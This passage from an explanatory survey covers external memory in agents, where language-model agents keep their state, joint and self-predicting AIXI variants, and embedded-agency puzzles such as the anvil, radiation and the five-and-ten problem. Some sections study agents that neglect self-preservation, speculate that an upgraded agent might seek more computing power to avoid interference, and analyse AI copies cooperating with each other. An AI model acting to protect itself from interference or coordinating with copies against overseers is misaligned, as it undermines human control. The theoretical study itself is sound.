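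Their Artifact Reduction Theorem concerns a history H with at least two observations, one of them an artifact. It states that removing one observation can leave a shorter history H′ that is just as useful for predicting the next observation:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The proof removes o′. This loses only the information that o′ adds to H′, which is zero because H′ still contains o, and o determines o′.

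The proof has a gap because it assumes that o also reveals when o′ occurred, which the definition does not require. Alice cannot tell from a folded page whether she stopped reading an hour or a week ago, and the next observation might depend on that. In a May 2026 talk, also called *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin presented a stricter definition with a condition on what happens between the two observations.

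The definition also covers cases in which nobody has stored anything. If a display starts at 0, counts to 9 and repeats, a 5 guarantees that a 4 came just before, so the 5 is an artifact of the 4. The theorem therefore shows that some observations are redundant, which is weaker than showing that the environment works as a memory.

The experiments address the more practical question of whether a visible trail lets a smaller agent perform as well as a larger one. An agent moves around a 13 by 13 grid and receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal, after which it returns to the start. Each cell has its own faint pattern of 8 by 8 black and white pixels. The agent sees its surroundings as an image of 3 by 3 cells, but it cannot see walls or the goal.

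Martin and colleagues used linear Q-learning, which computes the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels. They measured an agent's capacity by its number of weights per action, which ranged from 16 to 576. They also trained deep Q-networks with two or three layers of 4 to 32 units. They ran each agent 30 times per setting. The table gives the average total reward for linear Q-learning. Total reward equals the number of times the agent reached the goal.

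| Visible in the grid | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
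| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

In the first experiment, an agent with 16 weights and a visible shortest path to the goal reached the goal more than three times as often as an agent with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues infer that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. A linear agent would need 169 weights to value all 169 cells independently, but it can follow a line using a simple rule about a few pixels.

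The second experiment used other fixed markings: a slightly longer path, a misleading path that approached the goal and then veered away, a random path, and geometric landmarks. With each marking, at least one linear agent significantly outperformed a larger one that had no markings. The deep Q-networks showed the same effect with every marking except the misleading path.

In the third experiment, the agent left a trail that gradually faded. Only linear Q-learning could handle the changing images. The effect was statistically significant in one case, where an agent with 256 weights and a trail outperformed an agent with 400 weights and no trail.

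These comparisons need care. Even without any markings, agents with 256 weights did slightly better on average than agents with 400, so the smaller agent does not need a trail to beat the larger one. The agent with the trail reached the goal about 760 more times than an agent of the same size without one, but this difference is less than 1.5 times its standard error. The number of weights also determines how much of the image a linear agent sees. An agent with 16 weights sees only the central 4 by 4 pixels, so reducing its memory also reduces what it observes.

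A fixed path seems closer to guidance than to memory. The experimenters drew it, and it guides an agent that has never been there, as a signpost does. The results for 16 weights support this reading, because only the shortest path helped much. The largest agent did as well with the misleading path as with the shortest one, perhaps because any distinctive marks make it easier to tell places apart. Such marks would still not be a record of the agent's past.

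Martin and colleagues argue instead that reading may be more fundamental to external memory than writing. They assess their artifacts by criteria adapted from Michaelian's paper. One criterion is that a memory must be able to change, which fixed paths cannot do, so they suggest that the criteria need refinement. Their fading trail is a better test because it records where the agent has been. The agent received no reward for leaving or following the trail, so any benefit arose without training in note-taking. In his talk, Martin said that a few of these cases only approximately satisfy the definition of external memory.

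### Where a language model keeps its state

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and produces the next token. In a language-model agent, a surrounding program passes the model's commands to tools such as a search engine and adds the results to the sequence. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) distinguishes three places where such an agent has information: the network's *weights*, which are set during training; the *context*, the text from the current session that the model can read; and external sources such as databases.

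What counts as memory depends on whether the agent's boundary surrounds the network alone, the network and its context, or the whole program with its files.

| | Network alone | Network and context | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Part of the agent | Part of the agent | Part of the agent |
| Context | Observation | Agent state | Agent state |
| Written reasoning | Action, then observation | Agent state | Agent state |
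| Note files | World state | World state, observed when opened | Agent state |
| Automatic summary | Part of the next observation | Change to the agent state from outside | The agent's own update |
| New observation | The entire context | Text from users, tools, files and the summariser | Text from users and outside tools |

The weights usually stay the same during a session, so they determine the policy. They are agent state only if the history includes training.

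With the boundary around the network alone, the model has no memory between tokens. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe generation as repeated application of a function M to a growing sequence S:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ)

Models store some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. Unlike a person using scratch paper, the model has no memory besides the whiteboard.

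Text can serve as a model's state without explaining how the model reached its answer. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes a series of numbers, adding ten to each before writing it down and subtracting ten when reading it back. The program still computes the series correctly, but someone who takes the written numbers literally will get every one wrong.

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) treats choosing a token as an action in a "language environment", alongside actions in external environments. Written reasoning is then an action that the model later observes, like a note in a notebook. With this boundary, a language-model agent also resembles the agent in Orseau and Ring's model, because the surrounding program supplies the agent's entire memory at every step. But a model that selects tokens at random cannot simply check whether it would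 have produced the recorded text, and Orseau and Ring left open how an agent with a random policy could verify its record.

Most builders of such agents draw the boundary around the network and its context. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) observe that the full context usually serves as the agent's state. They tested whether the agent needs all of it by replacing the history with a compact state that a short program updates after every observation. A language model proposed variants of the program, and the researchers selected those that shortened the input without reducing task success. The average input fell by up to 71% in simulated household tasks and up to 57% in simulated science tasks. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). Much of the context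 was therefore unnecessary for these tasks, although a different model or task might need other information.

Files outside the context are harder to classify. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes memory as a system that the agent reads from and writes to, but its examples of actions on the external environment include both editing software and changing a shared memory store. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) moves even the user's prompt into the environment, where the model examines it by running code.

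*Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang et al., 2026) does the same with the agent's history. Its system, Scroll, keeps every event in a log outside the context. The model writes programs to search the log, and only their output enters the context, as an observation, so the agent has to act to remember. On a test with histories of 10 million tokens, Scroll scored 73.1%, 5.1 points above the best published memory system, although the systems used different language models.

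Automatic summarising shows most clearly why the boundary matters. When the context is nearly full, the program may use a language model to condense it. The summarising prompt in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) states that the summary will replace the whole history and that the agent will see nothing else. Whether this is ordinary forgetting or the environment rewriting the agent's memory depends on whether the summariser is part of the agent.

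*MarkovSim* (2026) points out that a summary may omit what a later task needs, that cutting off old text loses everything before the cut, and that external notes help only if the agent retrieves them at the right time. In *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, Waites (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. If the summary keeps only the sport, the agent may later offer betting tips.

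Waites also asked an agent whether its context had been summarised, just after a separate process had summarised it. The agent said no and described the summary as a briefing from the start of the conversation. It answered correctly once the program added a count of past summaries to the context. This was a single informal test, but the mistake is understandable because nothing in the agent's state recorded the change. The count served the same purpose as the watch in Orseau and Ring's model, and like the watch, it is useful only if the process that supplies it is reliable.

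When Scroll removes old text from the context, it leaves an index of what is missing, and the model can retrieve the original wording from the log. The model's programs can read the log but not change it, which protects the record from the model's mistakes but not from changes by whoever runs the system.

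## Can an agent treat its own actions as data?

AIXI remembers both its actions and its percepts, but its hypotheses take the actions as inputs and predict only the percepts. The alternative is a *joint distribution*, which predicts actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis then describes the agent along with the rest of the world, and the agent can learn about the world from its own behaviour.

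### Joint AIXI

Hutter suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables drawn from the universal distribution and then conditioning on them. Wyeth and Hutter worked this out in 2025 and called the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. It applies ordinary Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and predicts the next percept by dividing one probability by another:

ξ(e | history, a) = ξ(history, a, e) / ξ(history, a)

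Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, using these predictions. In AIXI, the weight w(ν) of each hypothesis ν changes only after each percept. In joint AIXI, the weight also changes after each action, by a factor of ν(a | history) / ξ(a | history).

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, it is in a workshop, where it presses its button 90% of the time and the lamp works. In the second, it is in a storeroom, where it presses the button 10% of the time and the lamp is broken. AIXI assigns probability 0.5 to the lamp lighting if it presses the button. Joint AIXI treats the press as evidence that it is in the workshop, so it assigns probability 0.9.

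Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome when the action itself counts as evidence about the world, whereas *causal decision theory* considers only what the action would cause.

The figure of 0.9 is odd because neither hypothesis describes how Joint AIXI chooses. It presses the button because its planning formula favours pressing, not because of a 90% or 10% habit.

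### A world that echoes the action

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in an environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. A short program describes this environment, so AIXI's mixture learns it whatever the agent does.

The joint mixture can fail to learn it. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before. For some of these sequences, the probability that the universal distribution assigns to the correct copy infinitely often falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that amount were 1%, the probabilities for k such copies would multiply to at most 0.99ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

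AIXI's mixture always gives the complete series of echoes a probability at least as large as the echo program's weight. The joint mixture therefore does not *dominate* AIXI's, meaning that there is no constant c > 0 for which it gives every series of percepts at least c times the probability that AIXI's mixture does. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the joint one either.

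Normalising the joint mixture restores learning in deterministic environments. The universal distribution is only a semimeasure, and normalisation rescales its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. The probability of the correct percept then converges to 1 in every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever actions the agent takes. The joint mixture therefore failed in the echo environment because it kept assigning some probability to the sequence ending. Normalisation would not have corrected the failure if that probability had been assigned to the wrong echo. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the convergence result extends to environments with chance, but the question is open.

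These theorems let an adversary choose the actions because Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about which actions joint AIXI would choose. But the action sequence that makes learning fail cannot be computable, since otherwise a program could print the whole history and the universal distribution would learn it. In the echo environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. An agent that did so would have an entirely predictable history, and the negative theorem would not apply to it. Joint AIXI lacks the guarantee that AIXI has, but nobody has shown that it would behave badly.

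### An agent outside its own hypotheses

The root difficulty is that AIXI is harder to compute than any hypothesis it considers. In the original theory, this is a problem only if the world contains a second AIXI. If the hypotheses must also predict actions, it is a problem even for a lone agent, because its own behaviour is part of the data.

Adding the agent's policy to the list of hypotheses does not solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe two agents that model each other. If agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and so does its own best policy. Agent 1 must then add this new policy, which changes agent 1's best policy, and so on. The agents need a class of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who believe in that class. Game theorists call the problem of finding such a class the *grain of truth problem*.

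A *reflective oracle* solves this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?", where the program can consult the same oracle.

An agent that treats its own actions as data seems to invite a paradox. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are false. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the query. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the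 time, so the probability equals the threshold and the random answer is allowed.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to construct a class of strategies. The class contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of agents that are uncertain which strategies in the class their opponents follow. These agents may have to randomize between equally good actions, for the same reason that the oracle has to randomize.

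Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so an agent built on one is easier to approximate than AIXI, which is not limit-computable. The agent still has unlimited time to think, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as its main limitation. They note that it is unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself.

### Three ways to use the oracle

*Reflective AIXI* changes AIXI the least. Its hypotheses are environments that can query the oracle, so they may contain other agents like itself. But it still treats its own actions as inputs.

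*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour. It has one mixture for the environment, which it updates on percepts, and a separate mixture for its own policy, which it updates on actions. Instead of planning every future step, it asks which action is best now if it afterwards behaves as its self-model predicts:

a = argmaxₐ Q(history, a), where Q assumes that the self-model chooses all later actions

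This can lead to long-range planning. As the self-model learns that the agent always picks the best next action, it predicts that the agent will keep doing so, and each choice takes more future choices into account. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent planning k steps ahead comes to plan about 2k steps ahead once its self-model has learned this behaviour, and still further as the process repeats.

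*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines the two ideas in self-reflective AIXI, which uses the same one-step choice as Self-AIXI but with a single mixture over joint histories of actions and percepts.

| Agent | What it predicts | What its actions are evidence about | How it plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Percepts | Nothing | All later steps |
| Joint AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Itself and the world | All later steps |
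| Reflective AIXI | Percepts, in worlds that may contain agents like itself | Nothing | All later steps |
| Self-AIXI | Percepts and actions separately | Its own policy | One step, then its self-model |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Actions and percepts together | Itself and the world | One step, then its self-model |

The original account of Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's policy was among its hypotheses, but gave no example of a hypothesis class that meets this condition. Reflective oracles provide one. With such a class, Wyeth shows that the joint mixture and the product of the two separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor. The choice between them works like a prior assumption that experience can override. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions are not evidence about the rest of the world.

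An agent that predicts its own actions could become certain of them, for instance by reading its source code. To evaluate a different action, it would then have to condition on an event it gives probability zero, which means dividing by zero. Wyeth's mixture avoids this because it gives every finite history some positive probability. It is an open question what happens when that probability becomes extremely small.

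### Sink or swim

Wyeth uses an example called "sink or swim" to show what an agent can lose by predicting its future actions instead of planning them. An agent on an island would like to reach another island but would much rather stay than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose staying is worth 0.6, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI would plan to jump and then swim, for a value of 1. An agent that gives itself only a 50% chance of swimming expects 0.5 from jumping, so it stays. It therefore never finds out that it would have swum, and its estimate remains at 50%.

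One could build the agent to trust its plans, as AIXI does. But it could not then consider that something such as radiation in its circuits might interfere with its later actions. Wyeth considers this trade-off inherent.

The original proof that Self-AIXI converges to optimal behaviour excluded such cases with an assumption that Wyeth says "essentially assumes the conclusion". He proposed a more transparent condition in a theorem stating that, in a deterministic environment, an agent behaves almost optimally if it is sufficiently sure that it is in that environment and will keep choosing by its own rule. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as "currently broken" because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and the notice was still in place in May 2026. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the theorem, but doubts that it is true as stated.

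In the sink or swim example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own rule, and that this rule keeps it on the island. Jumping would break the rule, so if the agent conditions on jumping, it must predict what it would do next using only the other 1% of its beliefs. If those beliefs describe agents that sink, the agent expects jumping to be fatal. It therefore stays, as it predicted, and remains confident that it follows its rule.

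Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the original assumption in another way. They prove that a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth. They prove the same for a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment and predicts its future reward directly from its history and a candidate action. Because that reward depends on its later actions, AIQI also has to learn about its own behaviour.

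Random exploration does not fix Wyeth's theorem, which relied on self-trust. In this example, the agent will eventually jump and discover whether it swims, but a random action in the water could drown it. Drowning would not violate the guarantee, which, like other forms of asymptotic optimality, does not count past mistakes.

### Playing against a copy

Meulemans and colleagues develop the joint approach for worlds with several agents. They use the term *universe* for a hypothesis that describes both the agent and its environment. If the mixture of universes contains a grain of truth, its predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities.

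A universe can also represent a similarity between the agent and something else in the world. Two AI systems might share a base model, or might have independently found the same solution to a problem. One system's actions are then evidence about what the other will do. If the prior treats the agent's policy and the environment as independent, the agent's actions provide no such evidence, and it behaves exactly like an agent that keeps separate mixtures.

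A prior that favours short programs does not treat the agents in a universe as independent. A program for a universe with two copies of an agent has to describe that agent only once, so it is shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. Averaged over the prior, predictions that use such similarities are at least as good as those that ignore them, although they can be worse in a particular universe.

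The *Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* is the standard test. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are the agent's rewards. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does, so in standard game theory both players defect and earn 1 each. But if the other player is an exact copy that will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperating earns 1 more than defecting.

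Meulemans and colleagues also analyse two identical agents that do not know they are copies. The agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from the same distribution. With the rewards above, cooperating is better if the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

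Suppose that α is 0.3, that half of all policies defect in the first round, and that half of those defect again in the second round after mutual defection. The agents then play as follows:

1. At 30%, a copy is too unlikely, so both agents defect. A copy would produce this result with probability 0.5 and an independent pair with probability 0.25, so the probability of a copy rises to 46%.
2. Both agents defect again, and the probability rises to 63%.
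3. Both agents now cooperate, and continue to do so in every later round.

The agents can thus learn to cooperate by watching each other defect. Let m be the prior probability that a policy always defects against a player who always defects. The agents eventually cooperate only if α is greater than m/(1 + m), so if m is 0.1, α must be above about 0.09. Below this threshold, they defect forever, because matching defections stop providing new evidence before a copy becomes likely enough.

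Meulemans and colleagues call both patterns *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that agents of this kind get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games, if their mixtures contain a grain of truth and give every history a positive probability. But an equilibrium also depends on beliefs about actions the agents never take, which experience does not test. Wyeth's constant factor can matter for the same reason. Two priors may lead to equally good long-run predictions of what happens and still disagree about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

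Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it allows this cooperation and partly because it resembles current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. They also construct an alternative to reflective oracles, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can make predictions about universes whose agents use the same inductor.

### Actions as interventions

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, agrees that hypotheses should generate both actions and observations. However, his rule is that the agent's own actions are interventions and never evidence. The weight of a hypothesis p after t steps is proportional to

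w(p) × ν(o₁ | a₁) × ν(o₂ | a₁, o₁, a₂) × … × ν(oₜ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ)

where ν gives the probabilities according to p. The hypothesis also assigns probabilities to the actions, but the formula leaves them out.

Ortega's argument concerns two programs that predict the same responses from the world but different actions by the agent. Suppose one program goes left 90% of the time, the other goes right 90% of the time, and they start with equal weight. Ortega's agent draws a program at random according to the weights and does what that program would do. If the agent went left and this counted as evidence, the left-going program's weight would rise to 0.9, and the agent would go left again with probability 0.82. A random choice would start to become a habit, although nothing in the world's responses favored either side. Ortega's rule does not count the action as evidence, so both weights remain at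 0.5.

Wyeth and Hutter briefly consider a mixture with the same update rule. They turn each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing, so only percepts change the weights. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's mixture, so it learns the echo environment whatever actions the agent takes. For predicting percepts, the hypotheses can therefore describe the agent's actions without the difficulties that arise when those actions count as evidence.

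Ortega's rule creates a different problem: how the agent learns what to do. If two programs make the same predictions about the world but choose different actions, no response from the world can be evidence for one over the other. His solution is to let the world sometimes supply the action. For example, a teacher tosses a coin for each question to decide whether to reveal the answer or ask the agent for it. A revealed answer is an observation, so the agent can treat it as evidence about how to answer.

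Ortega proves that the total expected divergence between the agent's answers and those the teacher would have given is then finite. If each question has a single correct answer, the agent makes only finitely many mistakes on average. The bound is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that the agent has to answer, so it is nine times as high at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0.5. The result requires that the agent cannot tell beforehand whether the teacher will reveal the answer, and that the coin toss does not depend on the answer.

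Ortega's agent imitates examples, so it maximises reward only if it learns to do so from them. Ortega states that the theorem guarantees neither the best possible reward nor safety.

### One game under both rules

We can compare the two update rules in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. To isolate the update rule, let the agent choose whichever action has the higher expected reward.

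| | Actions are evidence | Actions are interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other cooperates, if the agent cooperates | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the other cooperates, if the agent defects | 0 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward for cooperating | 2 | 1 |
| Expected reward for defecting | 1 | 2 |
| Choice | Cooperate | Defect |
| Actual reward against an exact copy | 2 | 1 |
| Actual average reward against a coin toss | 1 | 2 |

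Each rule does better in one of the two situations. The agent that treats its action as an intervention expects 2 against a copy but gets 1, because it holds the other player's choice fixed even though the same calculation produces both choices. The agent that treats its action as evidence wrongly expects a connection between its own choice and the coin toss.

An agent's action is not always evidence about what an exact copy of it will do. If both run the same deterministic calculation, their choices must match. But if each samples its choice independently, as Ortega's agent in effect does, one agent's action can be evidence only about what the copies share, such as how strongly their policy favours cooperation. Such an agent would learn nothing about its copy from its own action if it already knew its policy.

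An agent can therefore reasonably treat its actions as evidence when it is uncertain about its own policy and that policy really is connected to the rest of the world. In the workshop example, an agent with an inborn habit of pressing the button could learn something from noticing the habit. But Joint AIXI would press because of a calculation that neither hypothesis describes, so its 90% confidence that the lamp works would be unfounded.

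## What goes wrong when the agent is modelled as outside the world?

An agent that predicts its own actions may still overlook the machine that computes them, which can overheat, break or lose power. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what is missing with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and can hold every possible game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what each one would do, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Embedded agents like her differ from Alexei in four ways:

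- They have no well-defined channels for input and output.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of the same kind of parts as everything else.

These differences are connected. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy may contain a copy of her, which makes it unclear whether her decision controls one body or two.

Demski and Garrabrant think AIXI is a good theory of Alexei, who acts on his world from outside, but that nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy, who is part of hers. Emmy is smaller than her world, and this alone causes trouble for universal induction. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers a predictor like Solomonoff's that tests only programs up to a certain length and running time. Suppose it runs a million programs for up to 1,000 steps each before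 every prediction. It then needs up to a billion steps per prediction, and so does any complete simulation of a world that contains it. None of its hypotheses runs for more than 1,000 steps, so it gives its own existence a probability of zero. It might still predict well with a rough model that leaves itself out, but the usual convergence theorem no longer applies. Reflective oracles allow an agent's hypotheses to include agents like itself, but only by assuming unlimited time to think.

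Wyeth points out that a complete theory of embedded agents would have to explain how to reason well on limited hardware, and would therefore amount to a design for superintelligent AI. He adds that some of the difficulties do not come from limited computing power. Three test cases help to separate these from the ones that do.

### The anvil

Suppose an approximation of AIXI runs on a computer and controls a robot arm that could drop an anvil on that computer. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI is a poor foundation for artificial intelligence because it is Cartesian, not because it is uncomputable. He lists "immortalism" among the symptoms.

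AIXI wrongly assumes that the world cannot alter its computation, so none of its hypotheses describes a world in which it stops choosing. It can predict that its camera image will go black when an anvil falls on its computer, but its plans still include decisions for afterwards.

AIXI's defenders reply that it only needs to predict what the anvil does to its rewards. A program that outputs zero reward forever after the impact predicts this well enough. If rewards range from 0 to 1, that is the worst possible future, so AIXI will avoid it. But if the engineers use only penalties, with rewards from −1 to 0, the same prediction makes the anvil the best option.

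AIXI also needs some reason to expect zero reward. While it is running, its percepts have never stopped, so its history never contradicts a program in which they always continue. A reader replying to *The Problem with AIXI* suggests that it could learn otherwise if it were spread over several machines in different places. Whenever it lost a machine, it could no longer observe or act there. The simplest rule that fits this experience also covers the last machine. If an exception for that machine takes 10 extra bits to describe, the rule without the exception starts with about 1,000 times as much weight.

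Hutter's more general defence is that people who believed in an immaterial soul still took care of their bodies. But people also feel pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. An engineer could give AIXI a similar signal by lowering its reward whenever sensors detect strain on its hardware. AIXI would learn to avoid the strain long before it had a good model of the cause.

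These defences show that AIXI can learn to avoid the anvil after suitable experience. Any learner might misjudge a danger it has never met, so some of the risk is not specific to AIXI. But a person who knows that they think with their brain can infer what a falling anvil would do to them without first losing part of it. AIXI cannot make this inference about itself, because it has no hypothesis in which the computer under the anvil chooses AIXI's actions.

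### The Heating Up game

In a game Soares devised, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10. To carry out X, the agent must reverse a hash, a calculation that is easy in one direction and extremely slow in the other. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and the agent gets nothing.

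This game violates the assumption that thinking has no side effects. In AIXI's model, the reward may depend on the history and the action, but not on how the agent arrived at the action. Suppose a quick program chooses P at once, and a slow program chooses it after an hour of failed attempts to reverse the hash. The two programs have the same policy, but the quick one gets a reward of 1 and the slow one gets 0. Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure assigns one value to each policy in each environment, so it cannot give the two programs different scores. Soares concludes that the measure is ill-defined in such situations.

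Wyeth considers the game a weak example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which calculations its hardware performs, it will learn how they affect the environment. One could draw the agent's boundary around a small scheduling program. Starting to reverse the hash is then an ordinary action, and heat is one of its effects. The scheduler could learn to avoid the calculation, or perhaps to spread it over a longer period. If the agent does not control its own computing, the game is arguably unfair, although the agent could still learn to predict the heat. Wyeth concludes that the details depend on where one draws the boundary.

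Redrawing the boundary solves the game as an engineering problem, but the scheduler is no longer the agent that the theory describes. AIXI completes its entire calculation before every action. Its best-known computable version, AIXItl, runs the same exhaustive search at each step and cannot decide to think less for a while. The scheduler's own thinking also produces heat, which its model leaves out. This is harmless if that heat is tiny, but the theory does not explain how much an agent should think. Wyeth himself no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computing power.

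### Radiation and altered actions

Wyeth proposes a harder test, in which overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent did not intend. In a simpler version, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor.

Suppose the robot earns 1 if it cleans such a room, 0 if it smashes the equipment, and 0.3 if it stays outside. It always means to clean, but radiation turns "clean" into "smash" 80% of the time. Its memory records the action it actually performed. After ten visits, AIXI has learned that cleaning earns 1 and smashing earns 0, so it plans to go in and clean, and expects to earn 1. It never learns that it will probably smash the equipment, because it plans its future actions and does not predict them.

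Radiation breaks the assumption that the environment receives the action the agent chose, because it changes the action before the robot records it. A faulty motor would be less of a problem, because the record would contain the intended action, "clean", followed by the poor result, and AIXI would learn how unreliable the motor is.

Wyeth and Hutter's solution, which Wyeth calls *hardened AIXI*, turns the radiation into a faulty motor. At every step, the agent ignores its recorded actions and does the following:

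1. It works out what its first action should have been.
2. It combines that action with the first percept it received, and works out what its second action should have been.
3. It continues in this way up to the present, and then plans from the reconstructed history.

This requires a deterministic policy, since otherwise the agent could not reconstruct its choices. Let f(a′ | a) be the probability that action a′ comes out when the agent chooses a. For a single step, the agent in effect faces an environment μ_f that combines the original environment μ with these alterations:

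μ_f(e | a) = Σ f(a′ | a) · μ(e | a′), summed over all actions a′ that might come out

In the radioactive room, choosing to clean therefore has an expected reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Over whole histories, hardened AIXI with altered actions produces each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI in μ_f. If f is computable, hardened AIXI handles the alterations as well as AIXI handles any other environment.

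Self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts together, also learns to stay outside:

| Agent | What it learns from its visits | Expected reward for entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Cleaning earns 1 and smashing earns 0 | 1 | Enter |
| Hardened AIXI | Choosing to clean usually earns 0 | 0.2 | Stay outside |
| Self-reflective AIXI | After entering, it usually smashes the equipment | 0.2 | Stay outside |

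These two solutions differ if a fault always swaps left and right. Hardened AIXI learns to choose left in order to go right. Self-reflective AIXI chooses right and goes left every time, because its predictions concern the action that comes out. Wyeth finds this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should tell us which action the agent wants if it has control. An engineer might disagree, because a robot that worked this way would not learn to correct for the fault.

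Hardened AIXI also handles the anvil problem better. Engineers could first interfere with its hardware in harmless ways and let it observe the results. It would learn physical rules for when its choices fail to take effect, and those rules would imply that crushing its processor would make the failure permanent.

Hardened AIXI needs an intact record of its percepts, so it does not help an agent whose memory the world can rewrite. The method also assumes that the agent can calculate exactly what AIXI would have done. A real machine would use an approximation, and after an upgrade it might judge its earlier choices to have been "altered" because it now calculates better. It might then conclude that more computing power protects it from interference, though nobody has proved whether this would happen. Hardened AIXI also still treats its choices as coming from outside the world, so it can discover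 its dependence on hardware only through the effects of interference.

### Five dollars or ten

Agents that understand themselves as part of the world face a different problem. If Emmy knows in advance what she will choose, she can compare it with the alternative only by considering what would follow from an action she will not take.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its small universe, and it searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions. It takes $5 if it can prove that taking $5 pays more, and otherwise takes $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing".

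1. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take $5.
2. It would then get $5, so the first half of P would be true.
3. It would not take $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of P would be true as well.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By a result called Löb's theorem, a statement for which one can prove this is itself provable.

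So P is provable, and an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. More reasoning doesn't prevent this, because the proof is valid.

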